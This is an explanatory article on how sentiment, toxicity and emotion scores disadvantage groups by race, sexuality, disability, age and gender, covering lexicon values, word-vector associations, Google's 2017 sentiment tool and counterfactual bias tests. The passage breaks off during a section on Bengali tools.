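# Discrimination through sentiment analysis in hiring, content moderation and government screening

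## What sentiment analysis is and how a score becomes a decision

Sentiment analysis is software that estimates how positive or negative an expression is, usually in a piece of text, though some products score a voice or a face. Its output, the sentiment score, is a number, often between −1 (negative) and +1 (positive) or between 0 and 1. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, traces the field to work on customer reviews around the year 2000. It was later used in commerce, intelligence gathering, public health and government policy.

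Reviews were an easy place to start because a reviewer sets out to praise or condemn a product, so the tone of the text usually matches the verdict, and a wrong score does little damage. Wrong scores can do more harm when an organisation uses the same kind of score to filter job applicants, employees, social media posts or visa holders. If texts by or about one group score lower for reasons unrelated to the filter's purpose, members of that group are put at a disadvantage, even though nobody wrote a rule about them.

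### Three ways to produce a score

*Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), a comparison of methods on political tweets, divides sentiment analysis software into three types: lexicons, trained classifiers and prompted large language models.

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words, each with a fixed positive or negative value. VADER, a free tool built for social media, is a widely used example. Ten people rated over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 to +4, and the developers kept the roughly 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters agreed enough. In VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, "okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

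Take the sentence "The service was good but the food was horrible." The program works through it like this:

1. It looks up each word. "Good" contributes 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The other words have no value and count as zero.
2. It applies its grammar rules. Here the relevant rule concerns "but": VADER halves whatever comes before it and multiplies whatever comes after it by 1.5. That leaves 0.95 and −3.75.
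3. It adds the values, which gives −2.80.
4. It squeezes the sum $s$ into the range from −1 to +1 with the formula $s/\sqrt{s^2+15}$. The result is −0.59.

The same sentence would score −0.15 with "and" in place of "but". The publicly available *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, contains the rules and the formula. For instance, "very" strengthens the next word's score by 0.293, and "not" multiplies it by −0.74.

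Lexicons are attractive mainly because of this openness, which lets a critic trace a bad score to the word that caused it. It also shows that every value depends on somebody's judgement. One person, Nielsen (2011), rated the 2,477 words and phrases in *AFINN*, another English list, by hand. Such judgements vary. Mohammad notes that people in some parts of the world see "dating" and "alcohol" as much more negative than people elsewhere do.

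Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled positive or negative, rather than assigning values to individual words. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Current classifiers usually begin as language models that have learned to predict missing words from the surrounding text, so they can use context. In Mohammad's example, "hugged" conveys affection when a mother hugs her daughter but no emotion when a pipeline "hugged the state border". A simple word list gives the word the same value in both cases.

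The drawback is that there is no list to inspect. The classifier learns whatever patterns connect the texts to the labels, including ones its developers never wanted. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) cites earlier research in which such scores shifted with the length and formality of a text. A classifier can also learn to associate the name of a group with a label. In 2017, news outlets reported that a Google sentiment tool scored plain statements of being gay as negative.

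The newest method is to ask a large language model. For *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), researchers gave nine such models a sentence and an instruction to label it negative, neutral or positive. This takes no training data and little skill, but rewording the instruction can change the score. Griswold and colleagues saw some scores move by around 0.1 between runs even with the same wording and randomness set to its minimum.

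None of the three methods is the most accurate on every task. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites correlations with human ratings of 0.59 to 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.20 to 0.30 for dictionaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports that on Turkish text, classifiers trained for the task still beat prompted language models. These results are all averages, so a scorer can agree well with human raters overall and still make most of its mistakes on one group's writing.

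### Tone and attitude

A single score for a whole text describes its overall tone. The restaurant sentence scored −0.59, although its author liked the service. Researchers call an author's attitude towards a particular person, thing or proposal *stance*, and treat it as separate from overall tone.

Sentiment and stance can be opposed in the same text. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes one tweet that opposes legal abortion in positive language and another that supports Hillary Clinton despite a negative tone towards her. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled tweets for both properties. Knowing the sentiment helped their software identify the stance, but was not enough by itself.

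Tone and attitude differ more in some texts than in others. Griswold and colleagues had two people rate tweets for their attitude towards Joe Biden or Donald Trump, then compared the software's scores with those ratings. For tweets that mentioned both men, VADER's scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the attitude towards Biden, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 model, reached 0.78 when the prompt named the politician. When the prompt asked only for general sentiment, the model did relatively poorly, especially on tweets about both men. So using a stronger model does not correct the error of measuring tone and treating the result as attitude.

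This matters for discrimination because people who complain about mistreatment have to describe it. VADER gives the same score, −0.54, to "It was horrible to be turned away for being Black" and "It was horrible to sit next to a Black passenger," because "horrible" is the only word in either sentence that has a value in its lexicon. A filter that acts on this score treats a person reporting discrimination the same as a person expressing prejudice.

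A text can get a strong sentiment score without using any emotional vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) describes running VADER on 480 short texts that avoid words for emotions. Many still got strong scores because VADER reacted to words for the events in the stories, such as "death", "died" and "violations". Technical words like "error" and "block" also triggered it in some deliberately neutral texts.

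Trained classifiers and language models can do better here, but their developers still have to decide beforehand whether describing a bad event counts as negative sentiment on the speaker's part. Mohammad gives the example "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis." The speaker could be sad or just reading the news. If such sentences count as negative, people who often write about war, racism or illness because they live with them will get negative scores for doing so.

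### Sentiment, toxicity and emotion

Two relatives of the sentiment score turn up constantly in the same debates, and they measure different things.

A toxicity score estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive, and it is mainly used in content moderation. The best-known source of such scores is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the people who labelled the training data used a looser standard, under which a comment could count as toxic just for being rude. The service also scores each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom. A score of 0.8 reflects the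 model's confidence that a comment is toxic, not how severe the abuse is. It is based on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic, which is not the case on any real forum.

Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some of its work is passing to prompted language models. In a support thread at Discourse, a maker of forum software, a reply to users of its Perspective plugin recommends a feature that uses such a model.

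Emotion recognition labels text, voices or faces with emotions such as anger or joy. For text, it uses familiar methods, such as an emotion lexicon that links "shout" to anger and "death" to sadness. Recognizing emotion from faces also depends on the idea that certain emotions have universal facial expressions, a theory that Mohammad describes as hotly debated.

Toxicity and sentiment scores measure different things. Discourse warns forum operators that Perspective's standard model would flag an affectionate "love you man" with an obscenity in the middle, although the message's sentiment is obviously positive. VADER's code lists the same obscenity among the intensifiers, alongside "very". A death notice, by contrast, is negative and sad but not abusive.

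The categories overlap in practice. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* converted emotion labels into sentiment by counting sadness, anger, disgust and fear as negative. The evidence on discrimination covers all three kinds of score, but bias in a toxicity score does not prove bias in a sentiment score, so each study below is labeled with the kind of score it tested.

### From score to decision

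A score does harm only when someone acts on it. The simplest way to act on a score is to set a threshold, the score at which a person or post passes, gets flagged or fails. Coral, comment software for news sites, has a default toxicity threshold of 0.8, which each site can change. There is no natural place to set a threshold. One version of VADER's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *vadersentiment* reproduces, sets the threshold for "negative" at −0.05, while VADER's *About the Scoring* sets it at −0.5. A harmless person or text that falls on the wrong side of a threshold is a false positive.

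A ranking has no fixed cutoff score. If an employer scores 300 recorded interviews and invites the top 20 candidates back, whether a given score is high enough depends on who else applied. When many candidates score close to the twentieth, a tiny difference can decide who is invited.

A vendor might also use the sentiment score as one of a dozen inputs to a larger "suitability" or "risk" score. This dilutes the effect of a biased sentiment score but also hides it. The applicant sees the rejection and perhaps the total score, but almost never how much sentiment contributed.

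Finally, the software can show a flag to a human who makes the decision. The New York Times has used a tool of this type, listed by Perspective API, to help its comment moderators. A person can catch a false positive that an automatic cut-off would miss. But the flags determine whose posts get a second look, so a group whose harmless posts score badly will face more checks even if the moderator is fair. The Discourse plugin has a gentler option, which can ask writers whether they are sure they want to post a comment that scores as toxic. This doesn't remove any comments, though some writers will presumably give up.

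Researchers also use scores to filter the text that language models learn from. This use is easy to overlook because it involves no decision about a particular person. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective this way. If the filter wrongly removes a group's harmless writing, later models are trained on less of it.

### Two kinds of harm and three questions

Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish several types of harm that language software can do, two of which matter most here. An *allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as a job, a visa, or the chance to take part in a discussion. A *representational harm* occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordinate standing, for instance by demeaning or stereotyping its members. Software that rates "I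 am blind" as a negative statement does representational harm even if no one uses the score outside the laboratory. It also does allocative harm if an employer rejects a blind applicant because of the score.

Public discussion often slides from one to the other, and from "an algorithm was involved" to "sentiment analysis was involved". Three questions keep the claims apart, and every case below has to face them:

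1. **Was sentiment scoring in use?** A company may advertise the feature without a particular client ever switching it on, and a system that searches for keywords or counts complaints may involve no sentiment score at all. Where the system scored toxicity or emotion instead, the answer has to say so.
2. **Did the scores differ by group?** This takes a measurement on comparable texts or people. A few embarrassing outputs show that the software can go wrong, but not how often, or whether it goes wrong more for one group than for another.
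3. **Did someone lose something because of the score?** The loss might be a job, a post or an entry permit. It is not enough that a person was rejected and that a biased tool was somewhere in the process, since the decision might have been the same without it.

A controlled experiment can settle the question about group differences but not the other two. A lawsuit or a leaked document is more likely to show that a person lost something, but the vendor keeps the scores private, so outsiders can't check them for differences between groups.

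## How words that name a group acquire a negative score

Sentences such as "I am blind" and "My name is Shaniqua" state a fact and express no feeling, yet some sentiment software scores them as negative. The score can come from a word list that gives a term a negative value, from the words that usually surround the term in ordinary text, from the training examples, or from the people who rated those examples. Several of these causes can affect the same product.

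### Values in a word list

The cause is easiest to find in a lexicon. In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Venkit and Wilson (2021) put different adjectives into the sentence "My neighbour is a … person" and scored each version with TextBlob, a free programming library. The sentence scored 0.00 with "tall", 0.85 with "beautiful", −0.16 with "black" and −0.50 with "blind".

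According to TextBlob's *Simplified Text Processing*, TextBlob is built partly on Pattern, another free library, whose English lexicon is public. The lexicon has a separate entry for each sense of a word. Its header, which the arts organisation Constant reproduces in *pattern elements*, gives the example of "ridiculous", which is negative when it means pitiful and positive when it means humorous. In Debian's copy, *en-sentiment.xml*, "beautiful" has two entries, scored 0.7 and 1.0. Their average is 0.85, exactly TextBlob's score for the word, so TextBlob seems to average all the senses of a word without working out which one the writer meant.

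This would explain the score for "black". The lexicon correctly gives the racial sense a value of 0.0, but it lists "extremely dark" at −0.4 and the colour at −0.1, and the average of the three is about −0.17. The other two senses therefore make the word's score negative even when it describes a Black neighbour.

All three senses of "blind" have a value of −0.5. That is reasonable for the two figurative senses, "unwilling to understand" and "not based on reason", which are insulting, but the third is the literal sense, "unable to see". Software that always picked the right sense would therefore correct the score of "black" but not that of "blind". Either somebody carried the figurative value over to the literal sense, or somebody judged that being unable to see is bad and recorded this as negative sentiment.

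VADER has only one value per word, so it can't distinguish between a word's senses. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, found that VADER marked down clinical terms the most, while TextBlob marked down everyday ones such as "deaf" and "blind". The clinical terms included "Attention Deficit Disorder" and "Hearing Loss". VADER probably scores these low because they contain "deficit", "disorder" and "loss", which are negative in most sentences but here are parts of a name.

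### Names and their neighbours in text

Software that represents words as vectors can give names like "Emily" or "Shaniqua" a sentiment score, even though hardly anyone would put them in a sentiment lexicon.

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program calculates from the words that appear near a given word. GloVe, a widely used method, counts how often words occur within about ten words of each other across a huge collection of text. It then compresses the counts so that words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. "Doctor" and "physician" end up close together, although the program has no definition of either. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

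*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) examines whether such vectors reproduce human prejudice. Its method is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. They are also faster, on average, when European American names are paired with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones.

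The researchers replaced reaction times with cosines. For each name $w$, they took its average closeness to a set $A$ of pleasant words and subtracted its average closeness to a set $B$ of unpleasant words:

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

They then compared the average $s$ of the two sets of names, $X$ and $Y$, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of $s$ across all the names:

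$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

The largest possible value of $d$ is 2, reached when every name in one set has the same high $s$ and every name in the other has the same low $s$. With GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and colleagues got 1.50 for flowers against insects and nearly as much, 1.41, for 32 European American names against 32 African American ones.

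They also tested names from a field experiment on hiring, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The European American names brought 50% more interview offers. With two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, $d$ for those names was 1.50 and 1.28. Software played no part in the employers' choices, so this is a parallel between human behaviour and text. The researchers who made the comparison raised biased résumé screening as a possibility if such associations got into hiring tools.

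Because $d$ compares two groups, journalists overstated the finding when they wrote that Black names were strongly associated with unpleasant words. Suppose one name has an average cosine of 0.30 with pleasant words and 0.20 with unpleasant ones, while another has 0.22 and 0.20. Both are closer to the pleasant words, the first by more. Bryson (2017), one of the three authors, warned against reporting one half of such a test alone. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) supports this warning. It used larger lists of emotion words and found that both sets of names were closer to positive emotions than to negative ones, the European American names more so.

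A relative gap is still enough to do damage in a ranking, or wherever a fixed threshold falls between the two groups' scores.

### An ordinary classifier from standard parts

Caliskan and colleagues measured vectors, and a vector is not yet a sentiment score. Robyn Speer, who worked on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge for language software, supplied the missing step in July 2017. The tutorial, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, deliberately makes the most conventional choice at every stage:

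1. Speer downloaded ready-made GloVe vectors for about 1.9 million words.
2. She took a standard public lexicon that lists words as positive or negative.
3. She trained a simple classifier to tell the positive words from the negative ones by their vectors. On the 10% of words that she had held back for testing, it was right 95% of the time.
4. She used the classifier to score every word in a sentence, whether or not the lexicon contained it, and averaged the results.

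In the fourth step, the classifier scores names and nationalities, although nobody assigned them a score. It has learned which regions of the vector space contain positive words, and it scores any other word in those regions as positive too.

The scores are log-odds, so they can fall outside the range −1 to +1. A score of 0 means that the classifier considers positive and negative equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of positive sentiment by about 2.7. "This example is okay" scored 2.80 and "meh, this example sucks" scored −1.18. Speer then tried sentences that express no opinion. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, but the same sentence scored 1.41 with "Chinese" and 0.39 with "Mexican". "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and changing the name lowered the score to 1.40 for "Heather", 0.98 for "Yvette" and −0.47 for "Shaniqua".

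A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores, so these figures understate the gap between the names. "My name is Emily" and "My name is Shaniqua" differ in one word out of four, so a difference of 2.70 between the sentences means a difference of about 10.8 between the names, which is about the same as the gap between "world-famous" and "fragile" in the same classifier. A single name has less effect in a longer text. In a 300-word cover letter, swapping one name for the other once would change the score by less than 0.04.

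Speer scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people to check whether a few striking examples reflected a wider pattern. Differences between the groups accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores. Chance alone would produce differences that large about once in eight million tries. Most of the variation was within groups, so a name's group did not determine its score. For example, "Alya" scored 3.92 and "Megan" 2.16, and "Mohammed" scored higher than "Hank".

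Speer then changed the vectors and kept everything else the same. She compared the results using the F-statistic, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. It was 13.0 with the web vectors and 15.6 with vectors made from Google News, so a more respectable source of text did not help. With vectors from Speer's own project, whose developers had adjusted them to reduce prejudice, it fell to 3.8, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 97%. This is good evidence that the vectors caused most of the gap. Because the classifier had no neutral category for names, Speer also tried adding 800 neutral words to the training data, and got much the same result.

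Other readers objected that no serious developer works this way. Speer replied the next month in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), which discusses Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, which had given higher toxicity scores to names such as "DeShawn". According to the post, Perspective's team denied any inherent bias against non-white names and blamed the way the system handled words missing from its vocabulary. The vocabulary included all the typical white American names. If the team was right, rarity in the training text is a separate cause of bad scores, but the effect on a commenter called DeShawn is the same. Caliskan and colleagues had already had to drop some African American names from their test because the names were too rare in the web text.

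The language models behind most current classifiers give a word different numbers in different sentences. The associations do not disappear in these models, but the evidence is less uniform. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) applied a version of the Caliskan test to models that turn whole sentences into vectors and got mixed results. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) used BERT, an early language model from Google, to suggest words to complete phrases about people, and then scored the suggestions for sentiment. For phrases about people without disabilities, 18% of the suggestions led to a negative score. The figure was 35% for phrases about mobility impairments and 29% for those about sight, but only 9% for Down's syndrome. Because the bias varied by disability, developers could not remove it with a single correction.

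### Hostile examples and human raters

The next stage of training, in which the model learns from labelled texts, can add another bias even when every label is correct.

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 comments, each labelled abusive or harmless. The word "gay" appears in 1,000 of them, and 600 of those are abusive because the developers collected many comments from places where people use the word as an insult. Among the other comments, 10% are abusive. A classifier based only on this word would give every comment containing "gay" a 60% chance of being abusive. A real classifier also uses the other words, which may outweigh the group term in a long comment. The bias should therefore be most visible in short, plain statements about oneself, such as "I am gay", because they contain few other words.

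A word can acquire a negative score from texts that don't insult the group it names. Venkit and Wilson cite an analysis that found gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction over-represented in texts about mental illness. A model trained on such texts will associate mental illness with violence, although many of the writers may have been sympathetic.

Venkit and colleagues tested whether posts about disability score low because the conversations are gloomy or because of the disability terms themselves. They used posts from Reddit and Twitter and changed only the mention of disability. The posts scored neutral on average when they removed it, and stayed close to neutral with most of the tools when they put in terms for people without disabilities. The scores dropped when they put in disability terms. The rest of the conversation was the same each time, so it can't explain the drop.

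VADER's raters saw each word without a sentence around it and scored it on a scale from negative to positive. They had no way to answer that the score of a word like "blind" depends on how it is used. If nine raters gave "blind" −1 and a tenth, who is blind, gave it 0, the lexicon would record the average, −0.9.

Quality control can make this worse. According to sentibank, a collection of sentiment lexicons, VADER's developers checked raters against words with known ratings and discarded a rater's whole batch if the answers strayed more than one standard deviation from the average. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it will also remove careful raters whose sense of the words is unusual, perhaps because they belong to a small group that uses them differently. The procedure is a reason to suspect bias, but it is much weaker evidence than a lexicon entry that anyone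 can look up.

Even a single careful person compiling a word list has to make arbitrary choices. Speer points out that the lexicon in her tutorial counts "ambitious" as good but "audacious" as bad, and "humorous" as good but "comical" as bad. Such choices probably do little harm on their own, but a classifier trained on the list uses them to score every other word in its vocabulary.

### Google's sentiment tool in October 2017

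The best-known example of this in a commercial product is Google's Cloud Natural Language API, which Google released in a public test version in July 2016. It scored sentiment from −1 to +1. Google suggested using it to follow opinions about a product on social media or to analyse call-centre conversations.

On October 25, 2017, the technology site Motherboard published Andrew Thompson's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad*. Thompson had been using Google's analyzer for a project when some of its scores seemed odd to him, so he tested it on simple statements of identity. It scored "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as more positive, "I'm a dog" as neutral and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. A report from The Inquirer, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, lists "I'm a homosexual" and "I'm a gay black woman" among the statements scored as negative.

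Other outlets repeated the experiment or reported on it, and their numbers differ a little. The table compares Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017), PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) and Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017).

| Sentence | Engadget | PinkNews | Mashable |
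|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm straight" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I'm gay" | −0.2 | – | – |
| "I'm homosexual" | −0.4 | −0.4 | – |
| "I'm a homosexual" | – | – | −0.5 |
| "I'm queer" | – | – | −0.1 |

Some of the variation comes from wording, since adding "a" changes the sentence. The tool also changed within a short time. Mashable first got −0.1 for both "I'm black" and "I'm a jew", but soon after Motherboard's story appeared, "I'm black" scored 0.0 and "I'm a jew" scored −0.2. "White power" scored 0.0. The outlets agree that being straight scored neutral or slightly positive and being homosexual scored clearly negative.

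Thompson also found that Google's tool reliably scored people's names as neutral, which is unexpected given that names were the most striking failure of Speer's classifier. A developer who tested only names would have judged Google's tool fair.

Google declined to tell Motherboard how it had trained the tool, so the cause can only be inferred. Thompson's best clue was the word "Jew", which researchers had looked into in 2006, when an antisemitic site was the top Google result for it. They found that hate sites tended to write "Jew", while news sites and other sources were more likely to write "Jewish". On the web, "Jew" would therefore tend to appear in more hostile text than "Jewish". Training a model on such text could explain the negative score, but so could badly labelled training data.

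Google did not dispute the results. A spokesperson explained that the company tries to avoid bias but sometimes fails, and said, "This is an example of one of those times, and we are sorry." Matsakis's *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased* reports the full statement, which includes a promise to "correct this specific case". Later tests would have to show whether the correction held.

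The first of the three questions has only a partial answer. The product did produce a sentiment score, and any company could use it, but none of the reports names a customer that used it to filter people or their posts. On the second, the scores did differ between sentences that were identical except for the group, but the evidence is a dozen or so sentences chosen because they looked bad, which cannot show how often this happened in ordinary text. On the third, there is no known decision in which someone lost anything because of these scores, so the documented harm is representational, not allocative. An annotator for the AI Incident Database recorded "No tangible harm", though the entry counts the negative scores for protected groups as an intangible harm.

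## What tests that swap only the group word have found

A counterfactual test is a systematic version of what the reporters did with a few sentences on Google's tool. Researchers take many sentences, copy each one with only the group word changed, and score both versions. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the group word.

### How to measure the gap

A good swap changes only one thing. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) start from "The conversation with that boy was irritating" and replace "boy" with "girl". Other replacements could change the score for reasons besides gender, because "woman" also changes the person's age, "lady" changes the formality of the sentence, and "sister" changes the relationship to the speaker.

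Suppose a classifier scores texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and gives the sentence about the boy a 2 and the one about the girl a 1. The difference for this pair is 2 − 1 = 1. The researchers then average the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$\text{mean difference}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(s_i\mid a)-R(s_i\mid b)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $a$ marks the version of sentence $s_i$ that mentions the privileged group, and $b$ marks the version that mentions the disadvantaged one. A positive average means sentences about the disadvantaged group score lower. On this scale the average lies between −4 and 4.

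The average difference can hide both the size and the direction of the differences in individual pairs. If 12 of 100 pairs differ by one point and the rest not at all, the average is 0.12. It is also 0.12 if only three pairs differ, but by the full four points. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) makes this comparison and recommends looking at the individual pairs as well. Differences in opposite directions also cancel out, so a tool that scores girls a point lower in half the pairs and boys a point lower in the other half has an average of 0.

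A tool whose scores never change in such a test may still be biased, because the test covers only the words and sentences its designers thought to include.

### First names

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) describes the best-known test of this kind, which compares names typical of Black Americans with names typical of white Americans. The test uses eleven sentence templates with a gap for a person. Seven also have a gap for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with … was …". The other four, such as "I saw … in the market", express no emotion.

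The person in each sentence was one of 60 names or phrases. Forty were first names from the study by Caliskan and colleagues, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other 20 were phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Each of the seven emotional templates used 20 emotion words, which gives 60 × 20 × 7 = 8,400 sentences. The four neutral templates add 60 × 4 = 240, for a total of 8,640.

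Kiritchenko and Mohammad tried these sentences on 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to an international competition. Each system scored tweets from 0 to 1 for one quality: anger, fear, joy, sadness or positivity. The organisers asked the teams to score the test sentences as well as the tweets, but explained their purpose only afterwards, so the teams could not tune their systems to pass.

No European American name is the natural counterpart of "Ebony" in the way that "my daughter" is the counterpart of "my son". For race, the researchers therefore compared each sentence's average score with the 20 African American names to its average with the 20 European American names, which gave 144 comparisons per system. They tested whether the difference was consistent, using a strict cut-off because they were running hundreds of tests.

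| Quality scored | Systems | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positivity | 36 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

In the positivity row, which covers sentiment scores, 29 of the 36 systems scored sentences with European American names higher, 4 scored those with African American names higher, and 3 showed no significant difference. The other rows fit the same stereotype. Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy.

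These 29 systems are not independent evidence, because many teams built on the same published lexicons and ready-made language models, and one biased resource could affect many entries. The count still shows that the problem was widespread among systems people were building in 2018, which matters to anyone assessed by one.

The differences were small on average. When the 29 systems scored sentences lower with African American names, the gap was about 0.01. Across race and gender, the average significant difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether a consistent gap of this size matters in practice. That depends on how closely people's scores cluster around a threshold.

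Individual pairs could differ by much more. Changing one word for a man to the equivalent for a woman produced the largest difference, 0.34. On race, the differences within any one positivity system spanned at most 0.15, but each was a difference between averages over 20 names per group, so a much larger effect from a single name could have gone unnoticed.

Gender bias was less uniform than racial bias. Of the 36 systems that scored positivity, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women, 9 to sentences about men, and 5 showed no significant difference. Of the 46 systems that scored fear, 23 gave higher scores to sentences about men and 12 to sentences about women.

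A system can show no significant difference between groups overall and still treat them unequally in individual sentences. On anger, the 12 systems without a significant gender difference scored women higher in some sentences and men higher in others, with an average gap of about 0.04 in either direction, and these differences cancelled out. The 21 systems that consistently scored women higher had smaller gaps, of less than 0.02. Most systems without a significant difference were also poor at scoring real tweets.

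The simplest system in the study was the organisers' own baseline, which used only single words as features and was trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. Unlike most of the systems, it gave slightly higher positivity scores to sentences with African American names, though its differences spanned less than 0.002. The tweets are therefore an unlikely source of the usual racial bias. The bias more probably came from the word vectors, lexicons and other data that teams added to improve accuracy.

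### Disability and age

Disability terms produce much larger score gaps than names do, at least in some tools. Venkit and colleagues built 1,920 sentences from ten templates, such as "I have a … friend" and "I am a … student", and compared each sentence with a version that mentioned no group. They used three measures, in which $f(x)$ is the score of a sentence without a group term and $f(x_n)$ is its score with the term $n$.

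*Score sensitivity* is the average change when the term goes in:

$$\text{mean}_{x}\,\big[f(x_n)-f(x)\big]$$

*Label distance* concerns verdicts instead of scores. If $A$ is the set of sentences that the tool labels positive without the term, and $B$ is the set it labels positive with the term, the distance is

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If ten sentences are positive without the term and six of those remain positive with it, the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. *Score deviation* is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across all the group terms, averaged over the sentences. It measures how much the choice of term affects the scores, but not which groups score worse.

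This is how much each term changed the sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to +1. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The common adjectives are "good", "new", "great", "big" and "high".

| Tool | Clinical terms for disability | Everyday terms for disability | Terms for people without disabilities | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
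| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A test that uses only clinical terms or only everyday ones can miss the problem. Someone who checked TextBlob with clinical terms alone would find nothing wrong. The label distances differed in the same way. VADER's were 0.47 with clinical terms and 0.17 with everyday ones, while TextBlob's were 0.00 with clinical terms and 0.72 with everyday ones.

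Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased against disabled people. This test only weakly supports that conclusion for Google's tool. Its score fell by 0.04 with clinical disability terms and 0.02 with everyday ones, but by 0.05 with adjectives like "good" and "new", so the drop may have little to do with disability. In the two toxicity scorers the researchers also tested, everyday disability terms raised scores by 0.06 and 0.10, while common adjectives left them unchanged.

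Every counterfactual test assumes that the two sentences should get the same score. This clearly holds for "Ebony" and "Amanda". It is less clear for "Depression", one of the five clinical terms, because a reader could reasonably find a sentence about a depressed child sadder than one about a child. The assumption is much safer for "deaf" or "autistic", where a negative score implies that being deaf or autistic is bad.

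In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested for age bias using real sentences. They collected posts and comments from a community of older bloggers, many of whom were arguing against negative views of ageing. From these they chose 121 sentences in which "old" described people or ageing, such as "Old age is worth waiting for". They replaced "old" with "young", "older" with "younger" and so on, and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools.

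Their headline result is that the "young" version was 66% more likely to score as positive than the "old" version. This figure compares positive with neutral verdicts and applies to the lexicon tools. For trained classifiers, the same statistical model multiplies the effect by 0.59. Since 1.66 × 0.59 is about 0.98, the classifiers showed no such difference on average. In separate tests of the 15 tools, 4 were significantly more likely to score the "young" sentences as positive. EmoLex, an emotion lexicon, was about three times as likely to do so.

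Díaz and colleagues also looked for bias in words that hint at age without mentioning it. With word vectors, a program can subtract "young" from a word, add "old", and find the nearest word to the result. In one set of vectors, shifting "stubborn" towards "old" gives "obstinate", and shifting it towards "young" gives "courageous". The researchers did this for 500 common adjectives with ten sets of vectors, put the resulting words into three simple templates, and scored the sentences. Compared with a neutral near-synonym, the "older" adjectives were slightly less likely to score as positive (0.91 times as likely) and the "younger" ones slightly more likely (1.09 times).

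### Other languages

Bengali has about 260 million native speakers but few sentiment tools. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) tested the 13 they could get to work from two public software collections. They tested them mainly on about 50,000 pairs of Bengali sentences that differed only in gender, religion or nationality. Some pairs came from templates and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, classic literature and legal documents. They counted a tool as biased only if it favored the same group in at least eight of ten separate portions of the data.

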